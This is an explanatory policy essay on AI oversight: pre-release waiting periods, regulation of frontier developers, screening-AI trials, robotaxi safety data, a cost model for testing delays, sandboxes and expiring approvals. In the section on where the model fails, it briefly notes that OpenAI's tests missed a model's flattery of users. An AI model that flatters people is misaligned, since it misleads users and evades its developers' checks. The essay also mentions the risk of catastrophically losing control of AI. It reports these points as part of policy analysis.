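The effect depends on how often companies train new models and how much each one helps. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 180 days. Using its previous model, it does research 1.6 times as fast as people alone, and the new model raises this to 2 times. Without a wait, the company does the equivalent of 360 days of unaided research in those 180 days. With a 90-day wait, it does

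*90 × 1.6 + 90 × 2 = 324*

That is 10% less. A 14-day wait would reduce research by only about 1.6%. If the new model made research 3.2 times as fast, twice the old model's effect, a 90-day wait would reduce research by 25%. The wait therefore slows research most when a new model is a large advance, which is also when evaluators most need time to study it. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a long wait might slow development only modestly.

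In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and argued that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically. A much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. A general pause would need an exemption for repairs, or it could leave people using models with known faults.

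The wait would also be hard to check. Someone would have to decide whether a new model is a significant advance and whether a project counts as safety work. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone makes these decisions in its 14-day trial. An embedded evaluator could check which projects had used the model, but some work, such as teaching a model to find software flaws, can serve both safety and other purposes.

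### Would the largest companies write the rules?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that companies with "armies of lawyers" would get to write the rules aimed at them and use those rules to keep out newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also relays his complaint that Amodei has no plan to keep the regulators honest.

Amodei replies that the law should apply only to frontier companies. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up like Argil would probably have no new duties. This limit addresses the worry about costs to small companies, but not about who writes the rules.

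Anthropic's draft bill makes that second worry more serious. It would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework. Bullock initially called the draft "pretty reasonable". But after Amodei's November essay, he pointed out that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it contained little of what the essay proposed.

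Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to have become legislation. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to revise the section on state laws. Amodei has since argued that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Bullock suggests a good test, in which someone else writes the strong bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

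### Can regulators judge a model?

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that government approval would therefore make companies appear safe without good evidence. Licensed testers could have expertise that agencies lack, but they would face the same problem if no reliable test exists.

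This objection is strong against requiring regulators to approve new capabilities, because they would have to predict harms that haven't happened, such as those a new model could cause after another year of development. It is weaker against letting them order corrections, because they only have to confirm that a fault exists. For example, a regulator can check whether a hiring tool rejects people with career breaks by submitting applications that differ only in that respect, and order a repair if it does.

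### Rivals abroad

Trump argues that strict rules could let China catch up. Amodei also worries about this, and wants the US to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and protect model weights from theft. He expects these measures to keep American companies far enough ahead to be more careful.

How much progress a company loses depends on the rule. In the first example above, the 90-day wait lost the company the equivalent of 18 days' progress in each 180-day cycle. If a Chinese rival were six months behind and improving at the company's original pace, the wait alone would let it catch up in about ten cycles, or five years. In the second example, the company loses 45 days a cycle, and the rival would catch up in about two years. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so repeated long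 waits could erase that lead.

Competition is a poor argument against most requirements to report or fix problems. Reporting that an agent opened Medicare files, or repairing a biased recruitment tool, takes some staff time but doesn't require a company to stop developing its next model.

### Reports that nobody reads

A company can meet a reporting duty without giving the regulator much useful information. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy, and takes this as evidence that a company could prepare one document for the law and another for its actual decisions. A regulator would have to compare both documents with what staff actually do, because having two doesn't prove that the legal one is misleading.

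In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity for such checks. They say the EU's strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, including claims about computing power and test results. Other laws can help too. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably delayed some training, because its share prospectus mentioned the delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

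Officials can also ignore an accurate report, as they did repeatedly during Robodebt. A law could require the regulator to acknowledge each serious report, name the person handling it and publish a decision by a fixed date. If the regulator decided no repair was needed, outsiders could challenge its reasons while the fault was still recent.

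## What does oversight cost, and how can the benefits be kept?

People may have to wait for a useful system or a repair while someone tests it or reviews the paperwork. Oversight also takes staff time, can discourage smaller firms and produces false alarms. Some of these drawbacks are much better measured than others.

### Staff time and delayed benefits in breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists are in short supply, yet many breast-screening programmes, including Germany's, have two of them independently read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women either to this double reading or to a method in which an AI model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

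*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes a trial in which an AI method cut radiologists' reading work by 44% compared with double reading, where two people read every scan. The AI method also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 under double reading.

If the same difference held elsewhere, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers for each year it delayed the AI method. We can't convert that into a number of deaths, because finding a cancer earlier doesn't always save a life. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, which suggests a real benefit. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, fell by 12%, but this could have been chance.

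Trials also take so long that the tested model may be out of date by the end. MASAI used version 1.7 of a model called Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. Under MASAI's rules, a clinic that kept the older version would have only one reader check about 64 more of every 1,000 such cancers. But the newer version was no better for interval cancers.

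### Smaller firms and false alarms

TechRound's *Experts Comment* points out that the EU's AI Act bases duties on a system's purpose, so a three-person start-up with a CV-screening tool has the same duties as a company of 10,000 people. The article puts the cost of assessing a high-risk system at six figures. It also cites a February 2026 survey in which 58% of EU and UK developers said regulation had delayed a launch. Average losses per firm were between €94,000 and €322,000 a year.

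The developers reported these figures themselves, and a firm may blame regulation for a launch that would have been late anyway. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems hadn't begun, and the article links the losses to legal uncertainty, so clearer rules might remove some of them. The survey measured delays but not how many firms gave up. Whittaker's *EU AI Act* describes an older survey of more than 100 EU start-ups in which 16% said they would consider stopping AI development, but they were only predicting what they might do.

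A false alarm can take a working system out of use. The MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator, warns in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) that a statistically significant change in a device's performance may not matter clinically. With enough scans, a hospital could detect a fall in accuracy from 95.0% to 94.8%. If it withdrew the tool because of that fall, patients would lose much more than they gained.

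Breast screening shows how false alarms add up. In an early analysis of the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI called back 22 of every 1,000 women for more tests, and about 15 of those 22 did not have cancer, according to figures in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The false-alarm rate was the same without AI. These false alarms were about patients, and the rate of false alarms about an AI system could be quite different.

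### What keeping robotaxis off the road might cost

Robotaxis have unusually detailed public injury data. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries (82% fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, including 55 fewer (95% fewer) in which somebody was seriously hurt or killed.

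Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so the difference comes to about 12 injury crashes a week. If the estimates are right and human drivers drove all of those miles instead, keeping the whole fleet off the road for 12 weeks would lead to roughly 150 more injury crashes, about 10 of them serious.

This is the company's own analysis, although outsiders can download the data and check it. It covers too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The baseline is also an average over all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a passenger who would otherwise take a taxi with a careful driver gains less.

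Insurance claims give some further support. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving newer cars. Waymo collaborated on that study too.

Waymo's figures also omit injuries to test drivers. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a TechCrunch report that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, caused dozens of these injuries in 2025. Engadget adds that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers when they launched in Austin. One company's good record is therefore a poor reason to rush another company's cars onto the road.

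A good average can also hide a particular fault. Rivers reports that Waymo's November 2026 recall covered cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. But a developer can often restrict the faulty use and keep the rest of the benefit. When Waymo stopped freeway driving during an earlier repair, its cars could still carry passengers on city streets.

### A simple model of waiting

Suppose a developer is deciding how many weeks, *T*, to test a new system before releasing it. Each week of waiting loses a benefit *b*. The system starts with a chance *q* of having a serious fault, and testing lowers that chance to *q* × *e*^(−*kT*), where *k* measures how quickly the tests find faults. A serious fault that reaches users costs *D*. The expected total cost is

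*bT* + *D* × *q* × *e*^(−*kT*)

Another week of testing is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected harm by more than *b*. The best wait is therefore

*T* = (1/*k*) × ln(*kqD*/*b*)

or zero if that is negative.

With the invented values *b* = 1, *q* = 20%, *k* = 0.5 and *D* = 100, the best wait is 4.6 weeks. If the developer can roll the system back quickly, reducing the harm from a serious fault (*D*) to 20, the best wait falls to 1.4 weeks.

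| Weeks of waiting | Expected total cost if a fault costs 100 | Expected total cost if a fault costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.4 | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| 4.6 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.0 |

So a developer can release a correctable system sooner. If the developer made rollback quick but still waited 4.6 weeks, it would do worse than if it had released the system with no testing. But the shorter wait leaves a 10% chance of a serious fault instead of 2%, so it makes sense only if the rollback works.

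For a corrective update, *b* includes the weekly harm from the old fault. If a fault in the new version would cost 100 and the old fault costs 10 a week, the best wait is zero. If *b* is 1 again, testing twice as fast, which raises *k* to 1, cuts the best wait from 4.6 weeks to 3.0 and the expected cost from 6.6 to 4.0, not counting the cost of the extra testing.

### Where the model fails

The best wait depends heavily on the starting chance, *q*, which nobody knows for a new kind of system. In the first example, the best wait is zero if *q* is 2% and 6.4 weeks if it is 50%.

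The tests may also be bad at finding the fault, as OpenAI's were with flattery. If *k* is only 0.05, the best wait in the first example is zero because more testing achieves so little, even though the expected harm is still 20. The formula assumes that the developer will eventually release the system, but it may be more sensible to design better tests or not release it at all.

Rollback doesn't reduce *D* when the harm can't be undone, as with a death or the publication of dangerous weights. For the worst outcomes, such as permanently losing control of an AI system, any figure for *D* would be a guess.

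The model also adds up everyone's gains and losses. An employer may save money by using a hiring tool early, while the tool's mistakes harm the applicants it wrongly rejects. A developer has a reason to care more about its lost income than about harm to other people, so it may release a system too soon. A regulator may instead delay a release too long, because the public is more likely to blame it for an accident than for a benefit people never received.

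### The case for speed and the case for caution

Waymo calls traffic safety a public health issue and cites a study by the research organisation RAND to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology. In the study's model, releasing cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

In the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, says California is taking on much of the "trial and error." He hopes companies will take "a slow stroll towards safe mobility" instead of racing. Other experts quoted in the article say the current data reflect limited operating conditions.

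RAND's argument is persuasive if the cars are already safer than human drivers where they will be used. Raifman's concern is strongest where nobody has shown that yet, such as a new city with snow. A company can partly satisfy both sides by expanding quickly in familiar conditions and slowly in new ones.

This disagreement is harder to settle for frontier AI, which has no equivalent of a crash rate. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warned in September 2026 that the company's current course would leave too high a risk of catastrophically losing control of AI. If he is right, the case for waiting is strong even if the benefits are large, because nobody could reverse such a loss. This reasoning supports Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining more than it would support a long delay to a chatbot's spelling correction.

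### Duties scaled to risk

Concentrating oversight where a mistake would do the most harm can reduce its burden. The AI Act does this by placing its heaviest duties on high-risk uses. Those duties haven't taken effect, so it is too early to measure whether they prevent harm at a reasonable burden.

MASAI is encouraging evidence for this approach, since it used two radiologists only for the scans with the highest score. But the approach depends on the AI model sorting scans well. In the comparison of Transpara versions, about 55% of the interval cancers did not get the top score from either version. Some of those cancers may not have been visible yet, but under MASAI's rules only one radiologist would have read the scans.

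Laws also have to classify systems' risk correctly. The start-up survey that Whittaker describes suggested that at least 33% of AI systems could count as high-risk, while the European Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. If the higher figure is right, the law would burden far more firms than the Commission expected. Exempting small firms would be a crude solution, because a three-person company's tool can reject thousands of applicants. A better solution would take account of how many people a system affects and how badly it could hurt them.

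Firms also need to know what the rules require in practice. In a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, 23 European AI providers described difficulties with the AI Act's technical standards. According to *Making digital regulation work*, the time allowed for applying the standards was unrealistic for most organisations, especially smaller ones. The EU's later postponement gives them more time but delays the protection for people.

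### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company can test a product, sometimes under relaxed rules. The best-known example is for British financial technology firms. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* compared firms that entered it with similar firms that never did, and earlier entrants with later ones. Entering increased the capital a firm raised by 15% and its probability of raising any by 50%. Firms from the sandbox were also more likely to survive, and they filed more patents.

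These results are good evidence that the sandbox helped firms, but they don't show whether customers were safer. Colin Payne, head of innovation at the Financial Conduct Authority, which runs the sandbox, says it helps firms identify protections for consumers (The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation*). To test that claim, researchers would need to compare complaints or losses among the two groups' customers.

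The evidence from the MHRA's AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI, is weaker. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven of 51 applicants. The research agency Woodnewton evaluated it through interviews, surveys and observation. Participants were mostly very satisfied but complained about administrative work. Many wanted the lessons turned into clearer guidance.

Woodnewton's evaluation had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the programme brought safe devices to patients any sooner. The MHRA could follow the 44 unsuccessful applicants to see whether the seven it chose did better, allowing for differences between the two groups. The Airlock's tests used past or synthetic data and stayed separate from patients' care, which protected patients but meant they did not benefit from the devices during the tests.

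Governments have been slow to set up AI sandboxes. The AI Act originally required every EU country to have access to one by 2 August 2026, but a year earlier only Spain had one fully running, and 16 countries had announced no plans, according to the German article *Regulatory Sandbox*. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on national sandboxes. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

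Relaxing rules can also go too far. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* argues that a proposed US law would lead to broad federal deregulation under the guise of promoting innovation. A regulatory sandbox is easier to defend if it limits how many people a trial affects, keeps the rules that protect them, and publishes its failures.

### Permissions that expire

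When a permission has an end date, the developer must show why the system should stay in use, so the regulator doesn't have to prove a fault before stopping it. In Vietnam's sandbox, each certificate states how long a test may last, where it may happen and when officials may stop it, according to Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox*. The certificate doesn't give the developer the right to release the system afterwards. The detailed rules took effect only in May 2026, so there has been little time to see how well they work.

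The same idea could apply to systems already in use. Suppose a regulator approves the tool for finding bleeding in head scans for one year, and renews the approval only after the developer reports how many bleeds the tool missed. A fault should then come to light within about a year, even if nobody complains. But if the review takes three months and the approval lapses in the meantime, hospitals lose a tool that may be working well. The regulator could prevent this by granting one short extension to any developer that sends its evidence on time.

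By the end of the year, however, some hospitals may have let radiologists go, and the regulator would be under pressure to renew the approval whatever the evidence showed. The regulator could make renewal depend on each hospital showing it can still read the scans without the tool. This would take some of the staff time the tool was meant to save.
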